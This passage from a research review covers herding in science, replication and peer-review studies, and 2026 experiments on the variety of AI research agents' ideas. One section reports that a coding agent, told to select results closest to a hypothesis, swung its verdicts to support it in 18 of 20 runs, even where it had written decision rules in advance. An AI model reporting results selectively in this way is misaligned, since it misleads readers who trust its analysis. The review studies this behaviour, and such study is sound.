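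The science writer Philip Ball points out that counting links is a crude measure of knowledge, since a chemist who works out how a known drug acts may not add a link. Repeated links count as wasted effort, as second visits do in Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape, although some must be useful replications. The strategies were also scored only on finding links that scientists had already published, so discoveries that nobody has made yet didn't count. The evidence that scientists grow more cautious is therefore stronger than any estimate of how much this slows them down.

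A companion study, *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013), built a similar network from 6.5 million abstracts. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links in new papers repeated known ones, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8% involved a new chemical. These shares hardly changed, even though the number of untried links grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known ones. An earlier study of yeast, *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge*, found a similar preference for the familiar. Halfway through the growth of one network of protein interactions, biologists had studied 390 genes. They would have studied about 655 if they had made the same discoveries in random order.

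Foster and colleagues then compared citations. Papers that only repeated known links averaged 8.38 citations, papers with a new link 11.00, and papers with a new chemical 12.90. A scientist who wanted citations would therefore be indifferent between repeating a link and trying a new one if the new project was 76% as likely to result in a publication (8.38/11.00), or 65% as likely for a new chemical. This indifference is Kitcher's condition for a stable division of labor, with citations as the reward. Foster and colleagues think that risky projects are less likely to be published than these thresholds require, so citations alone would favor safe projects. They suggest that some scientists take the risk anyway in the hope of a major success, since the winners of 137 scientific prizes had introduced new chemicals and links more often than other scientists.

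This is plausible, but failed projects leave no papers, so nobody knows how often projects fail. If new projects succeed 80% as often as safe ones, scientists are taking fewer risks than would be best even for their own careers. However, *Exploit or Explore?* modeled how scientific laboratories allocated their resources and concluded that they explored extensively, and that their output and citations would have fallen substantially if they hadn't. The two findings are compatible, because a laboratory can try many different projects within a familiar area.

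### Who enters a field when its star dies

A famous scientist's mere presence might keep a field on one approach. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this using the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who were still doing research. They used an algorithm that groups papers by content to identify 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked, and compared them with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive.

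After a star died, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The increase kept growing and made up for the decline within five years. Outsiders' papers increased by about 38% among the most-cited 1% of all papers, but didn't increase in the least-cited quarter. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central topics but seem to have brought different ideas to them, since the growth came from papers that cited none of the subfield's earlier work.

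It's less clear why outsiders had stayed away. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used their influence over grants or journals to keep people out. Outsiders mostly entered subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star, which suggests that they hadn't wanted to challenge someone so eminent. Fewer entered where the star's collaborators were a close-knit group or held positions that let them control funding and publication.

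Kitcher's model doesn't easily explain this. If everyone on an approach has an equal chance at the prize, losing one competitor barely improves a newcomer's prospects. The result makes more sense if credit depends on fame, as it did in the protein races, because an outsider who expects to lose the credit even when she is right has little reason to enter. But the study doesn't report what the newcomers would have worked on otherwise, so some of the subfields' gains may have been offset by losses elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields organized very differently, such as particle physics.

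### Scientists who use AI

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* published in 2026, is the largest of these studies. It covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A language model identified 310,957 of these papers (0.75%) as research that used AI, based on their titles and abstracts. Its classifications agreed well with those of human experts.

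The researchers in this study are people using tools. Support vector machines and convolutional neural networks were among the most common tools, and these find patterns in data but don't generate research topics. Large language models appear only in the last few years of the data. The results therefore provide little evidence about agents that choose their own topics, and studying ideas that agents generate alone requires separate experiments.

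Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers per year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. Some of this difference could arise without any benefit from AI, because the analysis of careers classifies scientists by whether they have ever published a paper that used AI, and prolific scientists have more chances to do so. If 0.75% of papers used AI at random, someone with three papers would have a 2% chance of counting as an AI user, and someone with thirty a 20% chance. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish that AI caused it.

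To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects are close together, then measured how widely samples of papers were spread. Samples of AI papers were 4.63% less spread out than samples of other papers. The gap appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over two hundred subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less. They describe the result as "lonely crowds" around popular topics.

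The conclusion that AI narrows science comes from comparing AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. Adding a narrow group of papers to a broad literature doesn't make the whole literature narrower. The literature narrows only if scientists give up other topics to work on ones that suit AI.

Hao and colleagues found that AI use had almost no relationship with a topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding, but was concentrated where data were plentiful. This could be because scientists move to data-rich topics to use AI, or because scientists already working on those topics adopt it. For example, one biologist might abandon a rare fungus to train a model on a large collection of protein data, while another who has studied those proteins for years adds a model to her analysis. Both publish an AI paper in a crowded area, but only the first makes biology less varied. Distinguishing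 the two explanations would require following scientists' topics before and after they first used AI, or seeing who moves when a large dataset suddenly becomes available in a neglected area. AI papers may also appear closer together partly because they use the same technical vocabulary.

Some of the 4.63% gap is therefore probably due to where AI is useful, rather than to a change in what people study. What people study could still narrow later, because AI papers received nearly twice as many citations per year as other papers. That gives a student who wants a career a reason to choose a field with enough data to use AI. If working in a crowded field brings more citations, the scientists in Kitcher's model lose their incentive to leave it.

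*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI were more novel and more cited, with large differences depending on how they used it. This is compatible with Hao and colleagues' findings, because a hundred papers could each combine ideas in a new way and still all analyze the same database.

In Fazelpour and colleagues' simulation, teams became more alike by taking the same advice. Tools like image classifiers don't give advice, so if they narrow science, they probably do it by making some questions much easier to answer than others.

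### Putting the measurements into the models

Some of these numbers can be used in the earlier example of ten scientists. When approach A always finished first, nobody left it, because leaving was worth less than the 0.075 of a prize that each scientist already expected. If the runner-up instead gets 79% as much credit as the winner, as in structural biology, leaving for B is worth 0.141, and the scientists settle at eight on A and two on B, which is one of the best divisions. With the 59% penalty that biologists expect, leaving is worth 0.094 and only one scientist switches. In this example, a milder priority rule therefore prevents herding, but some herding returns when scientists overestimate the penalty for being scooped.

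This calculation treats citations as the only form of credit, though jobs and prizes may favor winners more strongly than citations do. It also assumes that the runner-up used a different approach. In each race Hill and Stein studied, the teams were trying to determine the same structure, often by similar methods, so they were duplicating each other's work more than spreading the risk of failure.

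Most of the field evidence has the same limitation, because the models are about rival approaches to one problem, while the databases mostly record which molecules or topics scientists studied. These records don't show how many approaches a field takes to each topic, since it could study thousands of topics with a single method or a few topics with many methods each. The study of star scientists comes closest to the models, because the newcomers brought outside ideas to the same problems. None of these studies measures how often a community drops an approach that later turns out to be right, which is what Zollman's simulations are about.

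## Tests of replication and peer review in human science

Databases of papers record what scientists study, but not whether their results are right. Researchers have checked results by repeating studies, and have tested peer review by planting mistakes in papers for reviewers to find or by giving the same paper to two groups of reviewers. These tests show that human science corrects itself much less reliably than Merton's picture of constant scrutiny suggests. Any comparison with AI agents should start from these results rather than from Merton's ideal.

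### Repeating published studies

In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, using the original materials when they were available. Of the original studies, 97% had statistically significant results, meaning that chance would produce results that strong less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. Only 36% of the replications had significant results, and their effects were about half as large. The strength of the original evidence predicted whether a replication would succeed better than the characteristics of either research team.

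The newest large project is SCORE, a program of the American military research agency DARPA. It involved 865 researchers, according to *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports one part of the program, an attempt to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. The papers appeared between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals of business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. Some teams recruited new participants, while others tested a claim on existing data that the original authors hadn't used. Other researchers reviewed each plan before the work began.

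The replications found a significant effect in the original direction for 49% of papers, or 55% of individual claims. The rates were similar for new and existing data. Economics had the lowest rate (42.5%) and education the highest (63%), but differences of this size could easily be due to chance, since only 13 of the papers were about education. The typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications.

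Both projects used several criteria of success, and their results depend heavily on which one a reader prefers:

| Criterion | Psychology (2015) | Social and behavioral sciences (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The replication finds a significant effect in the original direction | 36% | 49% |
| The replication's margin of error includes the original effect size | 47% | 29% |
| The two studies' data are significant when combined | 68% | 75% |

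Combining the data gives the most favorable figure because it counts the original result as evidence for itself. This makes sense only if journals would have published the original study whatever it found. A larger replication is more likely to fail the middle criterion, even when both studies find a real effect, because its smaller margin of error is more likely to exclude the original figure. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria in all, with success rates from 29% to 75% and a median of 49%.

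The top row does not establish that research has improved since 2015, because the 2026 project covers more fields and its psychology papers, 49% of which replicated, are too few to compare on their own. The final sample was also not random. Tyner and colleagues completed replications for 164 of 1,500 eligible papers, mostly those that someone had the time, money and expertise to repeat. Nobody knows whether studies that are harder to repeat are more reliable or less.

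These rates don't by themselves imply widespread misconduct. In the earlier example of 1,000 honestly tested hypotheses, replications that never missed a true effect would succeed about 65% of the time. The observed 49% is lower, so either more of the original findings were false than in the example or many of the true effects were smaller than the original researchers thought.

### Why a failed replication may be wrong

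A replication can fail even when the original claim was true, because the effect may be smaller than the original study measured. In Tyner and colleagues' sample, the median original study had 206 observations and the median replication had 545. A replication of that size would almost certainly detect a correlation of 0.25, but it would miss a correlation of 0.10 about 35% of the time. If the true correlation is 0.10, an original study with 206 observations reaches significance only if it measures a correlation of about 0.14 or more, so every significant result exaggerates the effect.

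Tyner and colleagues report that replications in the SCORE project had a median power of 99.6% to detect an effect as large as the one the original study reported. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a replication has less power to detect a smaller effect.

A replication can also change something important without anyone realizing it. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behavior that used President Obama as a stimulus. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which feature of Obama mattered to the original claim, and the researchers may not know which one did.

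Some results suggest that such differences matter. For nearly 10% of papers, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction. If the true effects had all been zero, chance would have produced this in only about 2.5% of cases. Some effects may therefore have reversed under new conditions, though mistakes in either study could also explain the reversals.

A successful replication can mislead too, if both studies use the same faulty measure.

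### What reviewers miss

Peer reviewers can catch errors in a paper before most other scientists see it. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, tested 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers and sent all three to every reviewer. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30% in each.

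Between the papers, some reviewers attended a training session and others received a self-taught course, but neither helped much. Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

The average may understate reviewers' ability to detect errors. An editor needs only one fatal flaw to reject a paper, so a reviewer who has found one has little reason to list eight more. Reviewers most often caught biased randomization, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments that can invalidate the comparison. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified it. Fewer than 40% of the others did, so most of them either missed a flaw serious enough to reject the paper or didn't mention it.

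Reviewers also differed more than chance would explain. *Keep calm and carry on*, an essay on predatory publishers, reports a standard deviation of 1.9 in the number of errors reviewers found in the first paper. It would be about 1.4 if every reviewer had the same chance of finding each error, independently of the others. Some reviewers evidently found many errors and others almost none, so the choice of reviewer matters more than one would expect from the average.

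Three reviewers who each find 30% of errors would together miss 34% of them, and more if they tend to miss the same ones. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found reporting mistakes in 18% of the statistical results in psychology journals. Reviewers could often have caught these by redoing the arithmetic, which suggests that they miss errors partly because they lack time or motivation rather than expertise.

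### Agreement about merit

Reviewers also judge whether a paper is important enough to publish, a question that may have no right answer. Aczel and colleagues cite an analysis of 45 studies in which the average correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript was only 0.34.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice measured how much disagreement between reviewers affects decisions. In 2014, its organizers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

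The 2021 organizers repeated the experiment with 882 papers, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field*. The committees disagreed on 23% of papers, and would have disagreed on 35% if they had accepted the same number at random. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 51%, compared with 77% expected from random decisions.

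Most of this disagreement was not about errors. The conference accepted any paper that either committee had recommended, unless the other had found a fatal flaw, such as an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. The committees split on 203 papers, and the conference rejected only four of these for a fatal flaw. When the organizers asked the senior reviewers of split papers what had happened, 48% of responses were that the paper was borderline. In some other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or closely related earlier work that the other had overlooked. These failures of error detection seem to be a minority. The experiment can't measure how many flaws both committees missed.

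The two committees disagreed most about which papers were best. One chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would also be more arbitrary.

Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half the variation in reviewers' scores, after adjusting for how harsh each reviewer was, came from opinions that the other reviewers did not share. They also compared the scores with each paper's citation count seven years later. They found no correlation among accepted papers, but rejected papers with higher scores tended to have more citations. They conclude that reviewers were good at recognizing weak papers but poor at recognizing strong ones. The claim about strong papers is less secure, because accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes any correlation harder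 to detect. Citations are also only a rough measure of a paper's value.

More agreement would not necessarily be better. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted the papers with the longest reference lists would agree perfectly but choose badly. They add that varied mistakes can be preferable to consistent ones, which would lead reviewers to always reject the same type of paper. This fits Muller's model, in which an unpopular idea has a better chance with a few reviewers than with many. More than a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other good venues, so researchers with unfashionable work can try again with different reviewers. An agent whose work always goes to the same automated judge would not have that option.

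### Confirmation by independent teams

When several papers support a claim, its credibility should depend on how independent they are. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, tested this with claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular human gene. They compared 51,292 such claims from 3,363 papers with a large set of experiments that measured how drugs affect genes in different types of cells. Robots ran the experiments, so the measurements were not influenced by the literature or by a stake in any result. A claim counted as replicated if the measured effect was in the same direction, so random guesses would succeed about half the time.

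Few of the claims had received a second published test, and 89% had only one supporting paper in the collection. Among drug effects that were consistent across the robots' experiments, about 60% of the single-paper claims replicated. Claims with about seven supporting papers replicated 46% more often than chance, or about 73% of the time.

A 60% rate is much less impressive here than in the psychology projects, because half of all worthless claims would pass by chance. If the robots' measurements were always right, a 60% rate would mean that only a fifth of the single-paper claims were better than a coin toss. But the measurements are noisy and often come from different cells than the original experiments, so the true share is probably higher. Comparing the groups of claims is more informative than either group's rate alone.

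Danchev and colleagues then studied 2,493 claims that had support from more than one paper and a consistent effect in the robots' data. For each claim, they measured how much the papers overlapped in authors, methods and references. They also measured centralization, which is high when a few people wrote most of the papers about a claim and each of the others wrote only one.

Claims from centralized communities replicated less often. The odds of replication in the most centralized community in the sample were 0.36 times those in the least centralized, a difference that would lower a 75% probability of replication to 52%. Moving from the least to the most independent set of authors multiplied the odds by 6.3, and independence of methods had almost the same effect. These factors overlap, since people who work together tend to use the same techniques and read the same papers. When Danchev and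 colleagues analyzed all the factors together, centralization and the amount of published support accounted for most of the effect of the others.

Among claims with many supporting papers, those from decentralized communities had about a 45% higher predicted probability of replicating than those from centralized ones. A widely supported claim from a centralized community was about as likely to replicate as a claim supported by only one paper. The earlier formula for reviewers would predict this if the papers' errors, like those of reviewers, were highly correlated.

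When two papers on the same claim shared an author, they reached opposite conclusions 1.1% of the time, compared with 11% when the papers came from separate teams. Scientists who repeat their own work therefore seldom publish a contradiction, either because they repeat their mistakes or because they don't report results that conflict with their earlier ones.

Danchev and colleagues suggest that close-knit groups discourage outsiders from working on a claim or reporting what they find. Their data can't distinguish this from the reverse explanation, that a community can look centralized because its claim is false. If five outside laboratories try to confirm a false claim, fail, and publish nothing, the only papers left are those by the original team. On either explanation, a reader should be suspicious of a claim that only one circle of scientists has confirmed. The same suspicion would be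 reasonable when copies of a single AI model confirm each other's results.

For 77 of the study's claims, clearly more papers were against the claim than in favor, and the robots' measurements supported these claims less often than expected by chance. Published criticism was therefore usually right, but it was rare. Only 7% of all findings contradicted a claim, even though fewer than half of the drug effects were consistent across conditions in the robots' experiments. Danchev and colleagues suspect that many scientists don't publish results that conflict with earlier work.

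### More ideas to test

AI tools may be increasing the amount of work that needs checking. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. The scientists reported spending most of that time on more research, having a larger backlog of untested hypotheses, and needing to verify what AI produces. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes the early stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that AI has helped less in the laboratory.

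These are scientists' own estimates, in a study led by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, which develop AI. The backlog can be useful, because a scientist with fifty ideas and time to test five can choose the five most promising, and more of her positive results will then be true. But it hinders error correction if she spends all her time testing new ideas and none repeating old experiments, or if she publishes untested ideas.

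Scientists already accept many of AI's answers without asking it to clarify, check or revise them. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT and found that they asked for such follow-ups after about a third of requests. They did so more often when a request needed greater scientific expertise, which suggests that they concentrate on the harder cases. The figure is weak evidence of how many answers go unchecked, because scientists can also run the code or read the cited source, and the messages would not show this.

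Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an article based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, says the biggest question for science funders is how to validate the expected surge of AI-generated ideas. It also calls for new ways to sustain peer review.

Submissions to NeurIPS increased more than fivefold between its 2014 and 2021 experiments, but Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that decisions had become less consistent. The conference managed this by expanding its pool of reviewers, which is possible when more papers come from more scientists, because every new author is also a potential reviewer. This is harder when the same scientists write more papers. If each paper needs three reviews, a scientist who goes from one paper a year to three creates six more reviews for the same pool of colleagues to write.

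## Experiments on the variety of AI agents' research

Kuhn thought that differences in judgment kept scientists from all pursuing the same approach. Copies of one AI model lack most of these differences. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* describes three ways to make agents differ. An operator can rely on the model's random choice of words, instruct each agent to take a different perspective, or build the agents on different models. The last method should produce the deepest differences. Experiments published in 2026 tried all three, both with agents that worked alone and with agents that read each other's results.

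### Ideas from agents that work alone

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), Tang and Yang collected 219,655 ideas from AI agents in 155 research areas, such as pancreatic cancer and offshore wind power. Each agent read the titles and abstracts of five related papers and proposed a research question and a method. Tang and Yang combined five models with five frameworks, the routines an agent follows. In the simplest framework, the model answered immediately. In the other four, it could search the literature, and it revised its own drafts, discussed the plan with other agents, or held a tournament between rival hypotheses. Every framework called for novel ideas, and one called for ideas "unlike anything seen before".

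A language model then rewrote the ideas and a sample of human papers in the same format, and software placed each text in a space where similar texts are close together. Tang and Yang define breadth as the average distance between two ideas from the same area. The agents' ideas had a breadth of 0.554, 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for human papers. The agents' ideas were narrower in eleven of twelve fields. In mathematics they were slightly broader, but the difference could be due to chance.

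The agents' ideas also stayed closer to the five papers they started from. Their average distance from the center of those papers was 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five. This gap appeared in every field, including mathematics. About 90% of the agents' ideas included a method absent from the five papers, but only 10.5% included a new question.

The experiment's design probably explains part of the narrowness. An agent that reads five papers is likely to blend them, and blends vary less than the papers that go into them, just as families' average heights vary less than individuals' heights. The human papers in the breadth comparison were the starting papers, which were not written from five abstracts. The later human papers may have cited one of the five only in passing. A fairer test would give scientists the same five abstracts and ask them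 for an idea. Access to more literature seemed to help. Agents that could not search produced ideas at a distance of 0.265 from the starting papers, compared with 0.382 for agents in the best framework.

Four of the five models were small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters, and they produced 99% of the runs. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, was the least varied, with a breadth of 0.518 against 0.585 for the matching human papers, but this result comes from only 2,400 runs, all with starting papers from 2022. Mixing models added little variety. Two ideas from different models were 0.570 apart on average, which is within the range for single models (0.518 to 0.572).

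Repetition also appears when a model advises many people separately. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a small Claude model to suggest one research direction for each of 24 AI researchers, based on their biographies and publication titles. Twenty researchers got distinct suggestions. The other four formed two pairs whose members got nearly identical suggestions, all about measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis.

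Xu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates several candidate suggestions for each researcher and chooses among them, penalizing any that resemble those already chosen for other researchers. In a test on 95 researchers, it lowered the average similarity between a suggestion and its nearest neighbor to 0.608, from 0.663 when everyone received their own top candidate. The score for how well the suggestions fitted the researchers, which a language model assigned, fell by only 0.1%. A planner who could see all the suggestions together, like Kitcher's, could therefore make them more varied with almost no loss of fit. Handing out ideas at random would have reduced the fit much more. In the first test, the average fit fell from 0.765 to 0.594 when Xu and colleagues scored each direction against the other researchers.

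Agents that carry out their ideas may settle on one too soon. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents spent hundreds of hours of computing time on questions from two existing papers. The researchers behind those papers noticed that the agents' hypotheses resembled their own first approaches, a sign of both competence and conformity. But the agents committed to unpromising approaches too quickly, even though their instructions set a minimum time for early exploration.

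### Many analyses of the same data

Agents look much more varied when someone else has chosen the question. In an experiment on human researchers, 73 teams received the same survey data and tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the same task to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They had each agent do it 20 times with no memory of earlier runs, and compared the results with those of 20 randomly chosen human teams.

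Claude Code estimated an average of 53 statistical models per run, Codex 18 and the human teams 16. To see how much these models differed, Alizadeh and colleagues recorded which of 174 possible choices each one used, such as which countries to include and which controls to use. They measured the similarity of two models as the number of choices that appeared in both divided by the number that appeared in either. The typical similarity was about 0.45 for two human models and the same for two Claude Code models, but 0.70 for two Codex models. Codex therefore ran about as many analyses as the human teams, but its analyses differed less from one another.

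Every Claude Code plan compared alternative sources of immigration data, and 90% included a test that left out one country at a time. No human plan mentioned either. But half of Claude Code's runs used the same 13 countries as an earlier paper, compared with a quarter of the human teams. Its models were less similar to human models (0.38) than human models were to each other, so adding it to a community of human analysts would have widened the range of methods, and by much more than adding a second copy of Codex to the first.

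Some of the variety was accidental. In a separate test, Alizadeh and colleagues asked the agents to reproduce 72 published coefficients from the earlier paper. With the original code, both agents reproduced them exactly. With only a description of the methods, Claude Code got the direction and significance right for 69% and Codex for 78%, but they almost never matched all the published figures. The earlier paper and its supplement had left out four decisions about preparing the data, such as how to treat a code for missing income, and the agents filled these gaps differently from run to run. These differences show how much a result depends on unreported details, but they aren't tests of rival approaches.

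*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) also found substantial variety in analysis. It let agents built on four models freely decide how to clean the data, which variables to use and which method to apply, with a randomness setting meant to encourage different analyses. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), the agents' effect sizes and conclusions varied about as much as those of human teams in similar studies, and an AI reviewer judged 86% of the reports sound. The agent's model and assigned personality shifted the results even among the reports judged sound.

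Several things could explain why analyses vary more than ideas. An analysis involves many small decisions with more than one defensible answer, so random differences accumulate. A research idea depends mostly on one large decision, and a model may give the same answer each time it is asked for its best idea. Published analyses also routinely include alternative versions to show that a result is robust, so a model can learn to do the same from its training text. Tang and Yang's results fit this explanation, since their agents usually changed the method and kept the question. Alizadeh and colleagues fixed the question in advance, so their experiment could not have detected a lack of variety in questions.

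### Varied methods and uniform verdicts

Variety in methods is less valuable if all the agents draw the conclusion that the operator wants. Alizadeh and colleagues tested this in two ways. Telling the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy changed some of their methods but hardly changed their average estimates or verdicts. Telling them to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to that hypothesis increased Claude Code's verdicts in support of it from 2 of 20 runs to 18 of 20. Claude Code's estimates barely changed. The share that were significantly negative rose from 19% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. Codex's supportive verdicts rose only from 3 to 5.

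Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. Under ordinary instructions, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated in advance what results would count as support, and none of those 11 runs found support. Under the biased instruction, only 8 plans stated such a rule. Eighteen of the 20 runs found support, including at least 10 of the 12 without a rule but also at least 6 of the 8 with one. A rule written under a biased instruction evidently gives little protection, perhaps because the agent can write a lenient one or ignore it.

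Claude Code was following an instruction that openly asked for selective reporting, and nobody has given human teams the same instruction for comparison. The result still matters for a swarm because its operator can send one instruction to every agent, and readers would normally be convinced if 18 out of 20 analysts agreed after using many different methods.

### Runs that stay with their first idea

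Two runs of the same agent can differ a lot even if neither explores widely. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran an agent eight times on a programming problem with an open-ended score. The runs leveled off at scores between 68 and 100, and more computing time did not close the gaps. They then mapped the submitted programs by similarity, using a language model's judgments of which of two programs was more like a third. Most runs each stayed in one region of the map, which they call an idea basin. The variety was therefore mostly between runs, and each run spent most of its time refining its early choices.

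Cai and colleagues then tried to get runs out of their basins. At set points, their method makes four copies of the agent, each with all the files produced so far but no memory of the conversation that led to them. Each copy works for a while, and the run continues from whichever one scores best. On 13 tasks, with scores rescaled so that each task counted equally, this method averaged 0.78. With the same budget, a single long run averaged 0.47 and the best of four shorter independent runs averaged 0.54.

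This is some of the clearest evidence that variety among agents is useful, because the agent, task and budget were the same and only the organization of the search differed. On 11 of the tasks, a single run scored 0.45. The score was 0.55 with its memory cleared, 0.57 with copies that kept their memory, and 0.71 with both changes. An agent's record of its own reasoning therefore seems to keep it on the same approach, which helps explain why agents get stuck. Clearing the record doesn't always change the approach. In one polyomino-packing run, three of four fresh copies stayed near the old solution, but the one that moved to a new region did best. On a code-breaking task the method did worse than an uninterrupted run, which suggests that persistence works better on some problems.

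Variety also depends on how hard the task is. Cai and colleagues gave three smaller models logic puzzles of increasing size and found that a model's runs differed most when it did about half as well as a standard solver. Every run succeeded on easy puzzles and failed on those that were far too hard. Agents may therefore give similar answers simply because the problem is easy.

### Sixteen copies in a search game

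Well-connected groups did worse on hard problems in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, so agents that see each other's results might also do worse. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested this prediction with people in 2012. Groups of 16 players searched a grid for the highest payoff over 15 rounds, and each player could see the choices and payoffs of three others. Mason and Watts compared eight networks that differed in how many steps information needed to travel from one player to another. Groups with shorter paths earned more, contrary to the prediction. Mason and Watts thought this was because people copy only partly and inaccurately, which preserves some variety while news of high payoffs spreads.

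In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) repeated the game with 16 copies of an open OpenAI model. In 480 games, the copies chose the exact center of the grid for 7,677 of their 7,680 first moves. The center is a reasonable first guess for someone playing alone, but 16 players who all choose it learn the payoff of only one square when they could have learned 16. The instructions described each copy as one agent in a network, but the copies still did not spread out.

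He and colleagues then added one sentence telling each agent to choose its first square at random. This raised the average payoff by 9.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100, while the best and worst networks differed by less than 3 points. Shorter paths had no detectable effect on payoffs until the sentence was added, after which groups with shorter paths earned slightly more, as people had.

Zollman's simulations give every scientist a different starting belief, and this experiment shows how badly that assumption can fail for copies of one model. The experiment used one medium-sized model and one set of instructions, and a less geometric task may have no obvious center for all the agents to choose. The problem was also easy to fix, since an operator who knows that all the agents will start in the same place can give them different starting places.

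The agents copied more than people did. After the first round, 77% of their moves were within three squares of a neighbor's previous move (86% with the random start), compared with 54% for people. By the last round, the agents were two or three squares apart on average, and the people were ten. But copying was not harmful in itself. He and colleagues also tested simple statistical programs that estimate the payoffs of unexplored squares. These programs copied 74% to 75% of the time and ended just as close together, yet they found the top of the highest peak in 91% to 99% of games. The agents found it in 25% to 54% of games, depending on the difficulty, or 62% to 76% with a random start. For the programs, copying was strongly correlated with earnings (nearly 0.9). The correlation was 0.69 for people and only 0.25 for the agents with the default start, which often moved toward their neighbors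 regardless of the payoff.

The human benchmark is uncertain because the experiment included only eight networks. The effect of shorter paths is statistically significant if the 232 human games are treated as separate observations. When He and colleagues averaged the results for each network, the effect was the same size but no longer significant. The sixteen agents' results therefore don't contradict the human result, but neither experiment settles how a research community should communicate.

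### Groups that discuss their ideas

Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied discussion more directly, using over 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics. In each session, a few agents discussed a topic for several rounds and wrote one proposal together. Chen and colleagues ran 50 sessions per topic for each kind of group and measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct proposals a collection contains. For 50 proposals, the score ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 50 if they are all unrelated.

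The agents' assigned roles had a large effect on the variety of their proposals. Groups of early-career researchers with no leader had a Vendi score of 8.1, compared with 4.7 for groups of experts from different disciplines. A language model judge rated the experts' proposals higher for quality, at 8.5 out of 10 against 7.9. When all agents took part as equals, those in senior roles produced more varied proposals than those in junior roles, so Chen and colleagues attribute the experts' lower variety to expertise combined with hierarchy, not to seniority alone. The roles were only a few lines of instructions to the same model, so the result shows how the model plays an expert and is weak evidence about real interdisciplinary teams.

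The finding about group size is weaker. Chen and colleagues report that variety per agent (the Vendi score divided by group size) fell from 1.03 to 0.47 as groups grew from three to seven, and conclude that larger groups are inefficient. But every group wrote one proposal, whatever its size. Dividing by seven instead of three would have lowered the figure to 0.44 even if the extra agents had made no difference. The Vendi score itself rose slightly, from about 3.1 to 3.3. The experiment shows that larger groups don't write much more varied proposals, but it didn't test what would happen if each additional agent could start its own project.

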